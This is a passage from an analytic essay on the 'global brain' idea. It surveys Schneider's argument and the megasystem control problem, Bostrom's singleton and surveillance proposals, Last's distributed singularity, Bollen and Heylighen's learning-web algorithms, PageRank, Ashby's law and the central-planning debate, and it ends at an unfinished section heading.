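The American philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, thinks that a global brain could either have a controller or escape from everyone. Her Global Brain Argument has four premises:

1. AI keeps improving until one or more systems are "hyperintelligent".
2. One or more of these systems is a global brain, with an integrated presence across the internet that includes, or cooperates with, leading apps and search engines.
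3. People become nodes in this system, with two-way links to it.
4. If all this happens, these people are part of a global brain.

She concludes that "wired in" humans become part of a global brain. By "hyperintelligent" she means either a superintelligence, which is better than humans at everything, or a "savant", which has extraordinary abilities and serious deficits. Language models can write ten pages in seconds, but they also make up facts and tell users what they want to hear. She counts them as savants, so she considers the first premise already true.

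For the third premise, Schneider distinguishes two kinds of node. She calls a video camera that films a beach a u-node, for "unidirectional", because it only sends information. A person on social media is a "dynamical node", or d-node, who also receives a response and adapts to it. The platform records what holds the user's attention and shows more of it. Emotional material keeps people there longest, so they see a great deal of it, which affects what they believe and look at next. Schneider also discusses brain implants, but a phone is enough to make someone a d-node.

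The fourth premise follows more or less from the meaning of "node", so the argument depends mostly on the second. Schneider doesn't claim to have established the second premise. In the paper, which she finished in January 2025, she wrote that if it was not yet true, it would become true within five to ten years, barring unforeseen circumstances.

Being part of a global brain in this sense may not mean much. A supermarket customer with a loyalty card gets offers based on past purchases and buys different things because of them. By the same standard, this customer is a d-node of the supermarket, but we can't infer from this how much the customer and the supermarket influence each other.

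Heylighen also relies on this two-way link when he says that users steer the network. He stresses that their choices change the software, while Schneider stresses that the software changes them. Heylighen borrows a theory from William Powers in which a controller acts to keep what it perceives close to a goal, whatever disturbs it. By this theory, we can tell who controls whom by asking whose goal the loop between user and software maintains. Suppose a user wants to spend half an hour a day on an app, and its owner wants two hours. If the user cuts down and the app responds with more gripping material until use returns to two hours, the owner is in control, however often the user clicks.

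### Leashed systems and systems nobody controls

Schneider's definition leaves open who would be in control, which Heylighen settles in advance. She defines a global brain as a complex adaptive system, meaning that its parts adapt to each other and its behaviour can surprise even people who know the parts well. It needs some decentralisation but may have hubs that gather and route information. It is "leashed in", in her term, if an organisation controls it, and autonomous if it sets and pursues goals by itself. It can also be a bit of both, if an organisation often controls it but it sometimes acts alone.

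Her main example of a leashed system in the making is the group of services from Google's parent company, Alphabet, which includes search, email, maps and translation. She calls such a group a "proprietary AI megasystem". The services share data and AI models and adapt to each other in real time. Their machines and users are spread around the world, but Alphabet sets the goals they serve. Schneider reports that about 92 per cent of all searches go through Google. Opting out is also hard, because a colleague may send you a Google document that you have to edit to get your work done.

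A distributed system can be used for surveillance because it combines information from many places. To get early warning of pandemics or cyberattacks, a government has to combine signals from many sensors and use AI to look for connections. It could use the same methods to connect its citizens' faces with their calls and messages. Schneider adds that people who know they are being watched police their own behaviour, as people do in front of Orwell's telescreens. She also suspects that governments run "shadow megasystems", secret systems that draw on companies' public ones. She has no direct evidence for them and relies on the reasonable assumption that security services would want such data. If she is right, people who use a company's services may also be nodes in a government's system without knowing it.

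The opposite danger is a network that nobody controls. Each AI company tries to make its own products safe, but on the internet these products compete and interact with those of other companies. Schneider and her colleague Kyle Kilian call this the megasystem control problem. Safety measures designed for one product may not work with those designed for another, and no company or government has authority over the whole network. Schneider says that studying one product at a time is like studying a single bird to explain how a flock behaves. Even a dictator who designed a global brain to be controllable might lose control of it.

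Her evidence that such a combination would become an agent with goals of its own is weak. She cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI programs played simulated hide-and-seek and began to stockpile objects to gain an advantage. This shows that competing programs can find tactics that nobody planned. But the game rewarded the programs for winning, and they did not merge into anything larger. A stock market crash is a better comparison, because it can hurt almost everyone even if nobody wanted it.

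Schneider also thinks that the members of a larger system lose some freedom when it forms, as single cells did when they joined to make bodies. Heylighen answers this kind of worry with the example of traffic rules. Drivers give up the choice of which side of the road to use, and in return can travel quickly and safely almost anywhere. The example works for rules where people mainly need to agree and hardly care which rule is chosen. It is less convincing for rules about what people may say or read, because the losing side gives up something it wanted.

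To find out who controls a global brain, we also have to know what belongs to it. A single app can be part of several networks that use its data differently, and those networks may also include hidden companies, governments or AI agents. Schneider calls this the network identification problem. It means we can't conclude that a system has no controller just because we don't see one. It also makes her own forecast hard to check, because if experts can't tell where a global brain begins and ends, they may not be able to say in 2035 whether one has arrived. Still, a court can order a company to disclose who receives its data, and an engineer can cut a connection and see what stops working.

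### The case for a central authority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave reasons to want a central authority. He defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could stop an arms race that every country would like to end but none can end alone. The great risk is that a whole civilisation goes bad if its singleton does. When a single country adopts a ruinous system, its people may emigrate, and the example of better-run countries may inspire reform. People under a bad singleton would have no better-run country to move to or copy, and the same would be true under a bad global brain if Heylighen is right that there will be only one.

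Bostrom makes a stronger case for central authority in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and some grey ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, because they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough, many science students could have destroyed a city. Governments could hardly have removed all the glass and metal from the world, and they could not have kept the method secret for long, because other scientists would have rediscovered it.

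Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, and no one can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

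Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this last group, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Threats of punishment would not deter them, so the police would have to catch them before they acted. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that hangs around the neck. AI interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or a police unit. He calculates that the system would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than one per cent of world output. If a state refused to watch its citizens closely enough, a global authority might have to force it to do so.

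Heylighen's market has no good answer to this danger. A market corrects errors after they happen, so it works only if society survives them. Bostrom accepts later correction for a severe form of global warming, because emissions take time to build up and it doesn't matter if a few polluters escape regulation. But thousands of people with homemade nuclear weapons would leave no time for it. Heylighen saw part of this problem, writing that easier movement helps weapons and poisons spread along with useful goods. He expects regulation to catch up "if short-term catastrophes can be avoided", whereas Bostrom's argument is about what happens if they can't.

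Bostrom does not recommend building the panopticon. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control every part of life. A world government with a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

Even if there is a black ball, universal surveillance may not be the only defence. In the comments on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, its author denied that mass surveillance would be necessary even if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions. Bostrom himself suggests a narrower measure against some biological threats, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine.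 This is still central control, because everyone who needs synthetic DNA has to go through those companies, but it doesn't put cameras in people's homes. It could work if the dangerous step requires special equipment, but not if household materials are enough.

### Last's distributed singularity

Cadell Last, who wrote his doctoral thesis at the Global Brain Institute, wants global coordination without a world state. In *Global Commons in the Global Brain* (2017), he expected robots and AI to disrupt work and increase inequality. He took this as a sign of an emerging "global metasystem", a form of control beyond markets and nation states.

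Heylighen had described the growing connections between people and nations as complementary to the emergence of global institutions that regulate their interactions. In a passage that appears in P2P Foundation's *From Ephemeralization and Stigmergy to the Global Brain*, Last objects that the connections grow more or less by themselves, driven by corporations, while the institutions, which people have to discuss and decide to build, hardly appear at all. This is a useful correction to Heylighen, who tends to assume that a need for regulation will produce it, when such a need can go unmet for years.

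Last thinks that if global brain theorists don't plan these institutions, other people will. One such plan comes from the American futurist Ray Kurzweil, who, in Last's reading, trusts free markets to lead to a machine-made utopia. Last finds another in Bostrom's United Nations talk on AI, and fears that this plan would lead to a global state run by a small elite, which would develop advanced technology in secret and prevent others from developing it openly. Last prefers distributed mechanisms to the state, and open access to private ownership. Last (2020), in *Global Brain*, calls the result a distributed singularity, a superintelligence that organises itself out of the connections between people and their technology.

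Open access is a good remedy for monopoly. If anyone can copy a service's software and data, users can leave an owner who treats them badly and still have the service. But open access to one of Bostrom's black balls would give it to the 8,000 people who might use it, and Last would need a distributed way to stop them. The obvious way is for neighbours to watch and report each other, which might be at least as unpleasant as the cameras.

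Last is also a little unfair to Bostrom, whose singleton doesn't have to be a secretive elite. It could be a democratic world republic, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on each other. Bostrom even counts cases where all advanced cultures come to accept the same basic values. By that standard, the global brain itself could become a singleton if the world reaches the consensus on values that Heylighen predicts. Last's metasystem might be one too, if it could settle disputes for the whole planet. Last and Bostrom both want the world to be able to act together, so they disagree mostly about who would take part in the decisions.

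Last's singularity might also come too late. In *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), a commentator granted that a benevolent global brain could plausibly come to organise the world, but saw no strong argument that this was more likely than a disaster in which single AI systems became dominant first. Last's point about institutions makes this worry more serious, because many countries would have to negotiate over distributed institutions, while a company can build an AI system on its own.

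### No one in control, or everyone

Heylighen describes control of the global brain in two ways that are easy to confuse. In his historical review, he writes that no individual, organisation or machine controls it, but in the FAQ he writes that all its members do. Nobody controls a traffic jam, since every driver wants it to end but none of them can end it. The people of a town who vote to build a bypass share control, because together they can change what happens even though none of them can give the others orders.

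Sharing control therefore takes more than removing the ruler. People who dislike what the system does need a way to find out what most of them want, settle their disagreements and carry out the decision. This usually requires an institution with some central part, even if that is only an office that counts the votes. Without such an institution, a network could have no ruler and still do things that nearly all its members hate. The competing AI products that Schneider worries about could end up like this.

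A market gives people shared control over some things but not others. Heylighen expects the global brain to find early jazz for people who like it, and to guide a public that wants less pollution towards cleaner products. A jazz lover can get what she wants whatever other people choose. But one person's shopping makes almost no difference to the air, so people who want clean air need an agreement that also binds those who would rather buy the cheaper, dirtier product.

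*Living Cognitive Society* (2016) treats governance as a separate challenge and presents "distributed governance" as a topic for future research. Any such scheme would have to bind its largest members as well as its smallest. For example, a vote by users would be only advisory if the company that runs the servers could ignore it.

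## Proposed designs: how a network could learn without a controller

The companies that run a network would have less power over its users if the network could learn without sending everything through one of them. Most early writers on the global brain gave too few details to show whether a network could learn this way. Heylighen complained in *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* that no proposal he had read was very clear about how the network would learn, think or solve problems. Those proposals included Goertzel's 1996 plan for a "WorldWideBrain", a community of intelligent programs spread across the web.

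Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, took the missing mechanism from theories of the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb had suggested that when two nerve cells are active in close succession, the connection between them grows stronger. Bollen and Heylighen treated a visit to a web page as the equivalent of activity in a cell. In their design every link has a number, its weight, which changes by three rules:

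- *Frequency*: when a reader goes from page A to page B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- *Transitivity*: if the reader then goes on to page C, a shortcut from A to C gains 0.5.
- *Symmetry*: each move from A to B also adds 0.3 to the reverse link, from B to A.

Each page lists its strongest links first and hides the weak ones. A hidden link stays in storage and can still gain weight, so it may appear later. The shortcut and reverse rules add candidate links that nobody has made, and which of them last depends on readers' clicks. Bollen and Heylighen chose the bonus sizes by judgement and did not think the exact values of the smaller two were critical.

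### Four pages and three readers

Suppose that four pages, called Bread, Yeast, Beer and Hops, are on four separate servers, the computers that store web pages and send them to readers. The authors have linked Bread to Yeast, Yeast to Beer, and Beer to Hops. All the weights start at zero, and a page shows a learned link once its weight reaches 1. Ana and Ben each read Bread, then Yeast, then Beer. Carla reads Yeast, then Beer, then Hops. The servers then store these weights:

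| Server | Weights of outgoing links | Learned links it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | Yeast 2.0, Beer 1.0 | Yeast, Beer |
| Yeast | Beer 3.0, Bread 0.6, Hops 0.5 | Beer |
| Beer | Hops 1.0, Yeast 0.9 | Hops |
| Hops | Beer 0.3 | none |

The link from Bread to Beer is new. Nobody clicked directly from one to the other, but Ana and Ben each added 0.5 to its weight by going through Yeast. A fourth reader can now skip Yeast, and if she continues from Beer to Hops, a link from Bread to Hops will start to gain weight too. In this way, a long path that many people follow can shrink to a single click.

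Each server stores only the weights of the links that leave its own page. No server needs a copy of the whole table or a list of who read what.

Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, also proposed searching such a web by spreading activation. The pages that interest a reader start with some activation, a number that stands for how relevant they are. This activation flows along the links, with more flowing along heavier ones, and a page's new activation is the sum of what it receives. Suppose someone wants a page related to both Bread and Hops, and each starts with 1 unit. If each page divides its unit in proportion to its weights, including the hidden ones, Bread sends 0.67 to Yeast and 0.33 to Beer, and Hops sends its whole unit to Beer, which ranks first with 1.33. The process can continue until the amounts become too small to matter.

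Heylighen and Bollen gave the example of a dog that keeps licking a mirror. If nobody has written about dogs and mirrors, a search for those words will fail. But activation could spread from "dog" to "animal", from "mirror" to "glass" and from "licking" to "touching", and so reach a page about animals that like to touch glass.

Small travelling programs would spread activation across a web of many servers. At each page, a program would split into copies, each carrying a share of the activation, and copies that met on the same page would pool their shares. The results would go back to whoever asked, so every search would have a centre, but it would be a different computer each time, and none would need a map of the whole web. This was still a plan in 1996, when, as Heylighen and Bollen acknowledged, spreading activation typically ran on a single computer with an index of all the linked documents.

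### The word experiment

In 1995, Bollen and Heylighen tried their learning rules on a miniature web whose pages were the 150 most frequent English nouns. A volunteer who arrived at *mind* saw a list of ten other words and could ask for the next ten. The volunteer chose the word most closely related to *mind* and moved to that word's page, which had its own list. The links started with tiny random weights, so the first list under *mind* began with *table*, *order*, *figure* and *party*. After every choice, the program updated the weights and re-sorted the links.

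The experiment ran twice, with different volunteers and new random weights, and the second run added the symmetry rule. Bollen and Heylighen estimated from requests to their server that about 600 people took part in each run, making about ten choices each. They assumed that most people came only once.

After 600 choices across the whole web, the list under *mind* began with *thought*, *idea* and *research*. After 4,200 it began with *thought*, *idea*, *knowledge*, *view* and *education*. There were about 22,500 possible links, but both webs were fairly well organised after 2,500 choices. The words also formed groups that nobody had specified. One consisted of *authority*, *control*, *power* and *influence*, and another included *love*, *family*, *bed* and *wife*. At least six of the twenty strongest links in the second run had gained weight from the shortcut or reverse rule before volunteers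 started to choose them.

In the first run, almost every path ended in one cluster of closely linked words, so the pages outside it had few visitors and remained poorly connected. The symmetry rule reduced this problem in the second run because each heavy link into the cluster created a lighter link out of it.

In *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, Bollen and Heylighen compared the two webs after 4,200 choices and found a correlation of 0.58 between their weights, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. This suggests that the random starting lists did not determine the outcome, though two runs with slightly different rules are not much evidence.

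They had not measured the volunteers' own word associations, so they could not compare the webs with the people who had trained them. Instead they wrote a program that chose links according to a fixed map of associations, and let it train 20 webs with 3,000 choices each. On average these webs had a correlation of 0.79 with each other and 0.82 with the map, so the rules had largely recovered it. The map came from the results of the human runs, but the test was not circular, because it checked whether the rules could recover whatever map the program used.

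A more serious limitation is that the program was always consistent, whereas a global brain has to combine the views of people who disagree. The only evidence on that is the 0.58 from the human runs. Neither test measured whether people find information faster in a web that learns.

### Trails and drafts

The volunteers coordinated without speaking to each other, because each found the lists that earlier visitors had shaped. This is called stigmergy, a word the French entomologist Pierre Grassé coined in 1959 for how termites build. Heylighen's *Collective Intelligence and its Implementation on the Web* describes how termites build a mound without any of them having a plan of it. At first they drop mud more or less at random. Bigger heaps attract more mud than smaller ones, so some heaps grow into columns, which lean towards each other until they meet in an arch.

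Ants find short routes in a similar way. An ant that returns with food leaves a trail of scent, and other ants tend to follow the strongest trail. If two trails lead to the same food, ants on the shorter one get back sooner, so its scent builds up faster and draws more ants, while the scent on the longer one evaporates.

Link weights can work like scent. If a designer rescales a page's weights after every click to keep their total constant, links that nobody uses will fade. The 1995 experiment only added weight. As the totals grew, each new choice made less difference, which is partly why the lists settled down. If people had begun to associate *mind* with something new, its list would have been slow to change.

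Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, calls this quantitative stigmergy, because the traces rank options that already exist. In qualitative stigmergy, a trace creates a new option. For example, someone starts a wiki page about a lighthouse and writes that it dates from the 1840s. A reader who knows the exact year corrects the date. Another sees the year, remembers who was designing lighthouses then, and adds the architect's name. Each edit prompts the next, although the three never discuss what the page should contain.

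Ants leave their traces on ground that no ant owns or can see as a whole. But a wiki, like the encyclopaedia on a single computer, has an owner who could take control by deciding which edits to keep.

### A hundred walkers in a maze

Norman Johnson of Los Alamos National Laboratory developed the simulation that Heylighen cites in favour of diversity. *Symbiotic Intelligence* (Johnson, Rasmussen and colleagues, 1998) describes a maze with 35 junctions, in which the shortest route from start to finish takes nine steps. One hundred simulated walkers first explored it separately. They could see only the paths at the junction where they stood, and took 34.3 steps on average to reach the end. Each walker recorded which path it preferred at every junction it had visited. On a second trip it followed these preferences, which cut out needless loops and reduced the average to 12.8 steps.

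Johnson and colleagues then averaged the preferences of many walkers at each junction and used the averages to guide a single walker through the maze. With more than 20 contributors, the guided walker needed 9 to 11 steps, compared with an average of 138 for a walker that moved at random.

Heylighen attributes the improvement to averaging. Each walker's preferences lean towards a good route but contain random mistakes, which mostly cancel out when many walkers are averaged. This works only if the walkers don't share a bias. The volunteers in the word experiment saw lists that earlier volunteers had shaped, so their mistakes may not have been independent.

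How the walkers' preferences were combined also mattered a lot. When Johnson and colleagues used the preferences of a new randomly chosen walker at each junction, the trip took about 45 steps, many more than the average walker needed alone. Replacing about half of the averaged preferences with small values, to imitate miscommunication, also made the group perform worse than its average member.

The simulation is weak evidence that groups need diverse approaches, because all the walkers followed identical rules and differed only in their random turns. It supports the narrower claim that combining people with different experience helps. *The Science of Diversity and Its Relevance in a Fast Changing World*, an account of the research on the project's website, adds that the group gained nothing when its members explored without skill. Heylighen thought the benefit modest, because it would seldom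 be worth employing a hundred people to find a route only slightly better than one person's.

The simulation had a central observer, because the researchers' program had access to all one hundred sets of preferences, but it did not need one. The average at a junction depends only on what the walkers preferred at that junction. If each walker had left a note of their preference there, the notes would have produced the same route without anyone collecting them in one place.

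### One standard or one database

The learning web could likewise keep its weights on the servers that host its pages, but those servers would have to exchange messages. When Ana clicks from Bread to Yeast, her browser's request includes the address of the page she came from, so Yeast's server can add 0.3 to its link back to Bread. The bonus of 1 belongs on Bread's server, so Yeast's server has to send a message there.

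The shortcut from Bread to Beer is harder to update. When Ana moves from Yeast to Beer, Beer's server receives the address of Yeast but not of Bread, the page she visited before Yeast. Bollen and Heylighen proposed adding a "Previous Referer" to the web's protocol, the common rules for requests between computers, so that Beer's server could send Bread's server a message to strengthen the shortcut. The 1995 experiment avoided this problem because one program on one server stored every weight and applied every rule. It therefore tested whether a network could learn using these rules, but not whether separate servers could learn together.

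Thousands of independent owners would have to adopt the same standard, and in the FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen concedes that agreeing on one would be "fraught with technical, economical and political problems". For example, a shop could send out thousands of false messages reporting that readers had gone from a popular page to its own. The other servers would need some way to detect this, and the simplest would be an authority that checks the messages.

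Separate servers also have little data to learn from. In *Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web*, Bollen and Heylighen note that most readers probably visit no more than five documents on any server, so each server receives only part of a reader's path.

The easy substitute is the huge database of everyone's browsing that Heylighen disliked. Its owner doesn't need an agreement with other servers about how to change their links, and the calculation is simple. In one version that Heylighen describes, the strength of the link from page *y* to page *x* is

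strength(*y* → *x*) = (number of people who visited both) ÷ (number who visited *y*).

Ana and Ben visited both Bread and Beer, and Carla visited only Beer. The link from Bread to Beer therefore gets 2/2 = 1, and the link from Beer to Bread gets 2/3. These results contain no names, which is Heylighen's reply to the fear of Big Brother. But to count Ana among the people who visited both pages, somebody first has to collect her trail in a database and match the visits to two unrelated servers to the same person, or at least the same browser.

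Bollen and Heylighen also imagined each reader's computer training a small personal web, whose weights would help order the links. But the collective weights would still have to come from a shared standard or a central database.

### PageRank

Google's ranking method, PageRank, avoids the need for a new standard by using links that people have already made. Heylighen counts it as quantitative stigmergy, because millions of authors who link to pages they find useful produce a ranking that none of them planned. It treats a page as important if important pages link to it. This sounds circular, but a computer can solve it by repetition. In a simplified version, every page starts with the same score and divides it equally among the pages it links to. Each page's new score is the sum of what it receives, and the process repeats until the scores stop changing. (Mathematically, the final scores are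 an eigenvector of the table of links, which means that another round leaves them as they are.)

Suppose the web has only three pages. Bread links to Yeast and Beer, Yeast links to Beer, and Beer links back to Bread. If the scores add up to 1, they settle at 0.4 for Bread, 0.2 for Yeast and 0.4 for Beer. Bread and Yeast each have one incoming link, but Bread scores twice as high because it receives all of Beer's score, while Yeast receives only half of Bread's.

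The calculation closely resembles spreading activation, with every page as a starting point. Each step calculates a page's score using only the scores of the pages that link to it, so in principle the servers could do it by passing numbers to each other, though they would need a shared standard for that too. One company can instead copy the links onto its own computers and calculate all the scores there, without asking page authors to change anything.

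Heylighen objects that PageRank does not adapt to how people use links. It also leaves out everyone who reads web pages but doesn't write any. A learning web would count their choices, but it would need data about what people read, which is much more private than the links authors publish.

### The four questions applied

The answers for the learning web depend on whether its owners build it with a shared standard or a central database:

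| | Learning web, shared standard | Learning web, central database | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Each server has its own pages' weights | One owner has all the weights and the browsing data | Links are everywhere; one company has the scores |
| Dependence | A failed server takes only its own weights with it | All learned links depend on the owner | The ranking depends on the company, but the links would survive it |
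| Sight | No server sees everyone's reading | The owner can see everyone's reading | The company sees all the links it has copied, which are public |
| Command | No server directs the others | The owner can change any weight | The company can change any ranking |

On sight, PageRank is less dangerous than a learning web with a central database. A rival can copy the public links and calculate another ranking, but it cannot copy browsing data that the first company keeps to itself. (A search company may also record what people search for, but PageRank doesn't require it.)

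The last row needs more care. A person who can change a ranking gives advice that readers can ignore, which is not yet command, but readers may rarely look further. In the word experiment, only about one volunteer in four asked to see more words after any given list, so a word far down the order had little chance of being chosen, however apt it was. Heylighen expects the influence to grow, writing that the internet will become a mediator that will "not only facilitate, but direct, and eventually control, interactions". If he is right, it will matter a great deal who can change the rules it uses.

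Even the version with a shared standard needs someone to write the rules. Bollen and Heylighen changed which words people visited by adding the symmetry rule, without editing any links themselves. The people who write a web standard could do the same for the whole planet, but only if server owners adopted the change, whereas the owner of a central database could make it alone.

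## What mathematics and physics allow

Server owners have more reason to adopt a shared standard if a network can do as well without a controller as with one. Several mathematical results favour having no controller, because a single office can seldom know or do as much as the people it directs. But a network with no centre needs more links or more time to pass messages, and its members find it harder to agree.

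### Ashby's law

In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, worked out how many responses a regulator needs. A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. Suppose that 1,000 different disturbances can affect a system, that its regulator has 10 responses, and that the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes. The regulator must use at least one of its responses for 100 or more disturbances, which lead to at least 100 different outcomes. To hold the system in one desired state, it would need 1,000 responses.

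In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn write the law as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V is variety, measured here as the logarithm of the number of possibilities. D is the disturbances, R the responses and E the outcomes. K is buffering, which is protection that requires no response, such as a thick wall or a full warehouse. Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the original numbers, so without buffering the example gives at least 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 outcomes. If a full warehouse makes each group of ten disturbances equivalent, the minimum falls to 10.

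Ashby's law is a good argument for distribution, but it doesn't show that a central controller must fail. Billions of people run into more kinds of trouble than any one office has procedures for, and if they deal with their own troubles, they have billions of responses among them. Ashby counted responses without asking who makes them, though, and an office with a million officials has many too. An office with few responses can also reduce the variety of disturbances. A handful of guards can run a prison because the inmates all eat, exercise and sleep at the same hours, and the uniform opinion that the Party enforces in Oceania makes people easier to control for the same reason. Under Ashby's law, rulers therefore have a motive to make their subjects alike.

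The assumption behind the law often fails as well. For example, a sprinkler can put out a fire whatever started it. Heylighen and Joslyn describe a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet still finds food and escapes poison in a complicated environment. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the idea "a limited tautology", useful for designing some controllers but not a general law.

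### Can one office plan an economy?

Economists argued for decades about a large practical case of Ashby's problem. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board could do the market's job by setting prices through trial and error. The board would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything that piled up, and publicly owned factories would adjust their output.

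The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that such schemes treated the facts as already known. If one mind had all the facts, he wrote, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic, but no single mind ever has them. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipper, for example, makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a central office, because statisticians lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision.

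Hayek thought that prices solve the problem. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin or switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive too, so their users also cut back. Hardly anyone needs to know what happened to the tin. Nobody surveys the whole market, but people's "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap" for the information to reach everyone it affects. The market coordinates people without any part that sees everything or commands the rest, and it is probably the best example of what Heylighen means by distributed intelligence.

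In the 1960s Lange replied that he would now put the equations on a computer and have the answer in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device from before the age of electronics, though he granted that some economies might be too complex for any computer. This reply addresses the speed of calculation, but Hayek had asked where the data would come from. Lange's older scheme answers Hayek better. A board that sets prices by trial and error needs to see only shortages and surpluses, so factory managers don't have to report their local knowledge to it. But the board would still have to group goods together to price them, and would miss the differences among them that Hayek cared about.

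Even the calculation is harder than Lange thought. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, considers a planner who looks for the most valuable mix of goods that the available labour, materials and machines can produce. If doubling the output of a good always means doubling the inputs, this is a linear programming problem. With *n* quantities to choose, *m* limits to respect and a permitted error of ε, the fastest methods he knew of carried a guarantee that the number of arithmetic steps grows no faster than

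(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*^2 × log(1/ε).

If *m* grows in proportion to *n*, this is roughly *n*^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. The Soviet Union had some 12 million distinct products in 1983. A winter coat in Smolensk is no use to a customer in Moscow, so the planner has to count each product separately in each place. With a thousand places, that makes 12 billion quantities. Shalizi generously assumed that a problem with 12 million quantities would take one second, so the full plan would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years. Calculating the best prices and leaving the quantities to the factories would be no easier, as far as anyone knew.

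Computers have since solved a problem of that size. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (2026) reports solving problems with up to 13.6 billion quantities on clusters of the graphics processors that also run AI. The method repeats simple steps that many processors can share. Shalizi's formula covers the worst case, and he pointed out that problems with a convenient structure might be solved much faster. The largest problem in the 2026 paper had about three entries in its table of constraints for each quantity. An economy would probably have more, since even a coat takes more than three inputs. Economies also have fixed costs, which break the rule that inputs double with output. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway even if it is nearly empty. No general method handles such costs quickly, though Shalizi adds that they also undermine the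 textbook case for markets, because they favour monopolies. Still, the number of goods alone is no longer a good reason to think central planning impossible.

Shalizi describes two other difficulties that faster computers would not solve. People lie to planners about what they have and what they can make, and mathematics offers no good remedy. Planners also need a goal, so they must decide the relative value of millions of goods, such as how many towels are worth one nappy. A dictator can't form that many real preferences, and if he delegates the details, his officials still don't know what he wants. Shalizi treats this as a case of Ashby's law.

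He doesn't conclude that markets should run everything. He recalls a story by the economist Herbert Simon about a Martian whose telescope shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The Martian sees mostly green, because most people work inside organisations that plan and give orders. An economy without a central planner can therefore still contain many organisations that each plan their own work.

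### Whether AI can gather local knowledge

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI could make those planners much larger, because it can turn know-how into data that a firm can move and lets a headquarters process more data at once. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies shops already took instructions from a central computer system on when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Hayek's shopkeeper knew about surplus stock that a distant executive would miss, but Walmart's headquarters can now find such stock in its sales data.

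Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support this with a model of a firm that has *N* similar branches. Its headquarters can keep track of *C* of them. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a branch manager's effort by λ, and α is the share of its uncoordinated value that the effort would have if the manager worked alone. Central ownership is sure to produce more than local ownership if

λ > (*N* ÷ *C*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1)).

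With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, if headquarters can follow only ten cafés, coordination has to multiply the value of effort about twelvefold before the formula guarantees that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, an increase of just over 20 per cent is enough. This holds only for knowledge that managers can hand over. Otherwise, local ownership is better in the same model, as Hayek would have expected.

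The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move from the centre to local owners. Managers at a restaurant chain's headquarters know a lot about marketing and supply chains that the local owners don't. With good enough AI, a local owner could forecast demand and manage stock alone, and would need the chain less. Goldfarb adds that this depends on wide access to AI, and that competition between models would limit the power of their developers. If every restaurant got its forecasts from the same company, the owners would depend on that company instead of the chain.

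*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) directly compares a planner and a market by having each run the same simulated economies of 150 sectors. The score combined unmet needs, inequality, pollution and other harms, and lower was better. In five economies held back for the final test, the planner averaged 0.11 and the two versions of the market averaged 0.27 and 0.31. But Fernández Salguero lists ways the design favoured the planner. The planner used the table showing which industries supply which, while the market's firms ignored it. In a typical economy, two sectors in five had no firm at all. The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. Fernández Salguero acknowledges that the result is therefore very weak evidence about real planners.

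Cheap computing solves most of the calculation problem. Sensors and AI solve the part of the knowledge problem that concerns facts somebody can record, such as how many coats are left in Smolensk. They can't record the ideas a tailor would have had if the decision had been hers, and they don't determine what goals the economy should serve.

### Votes and averages

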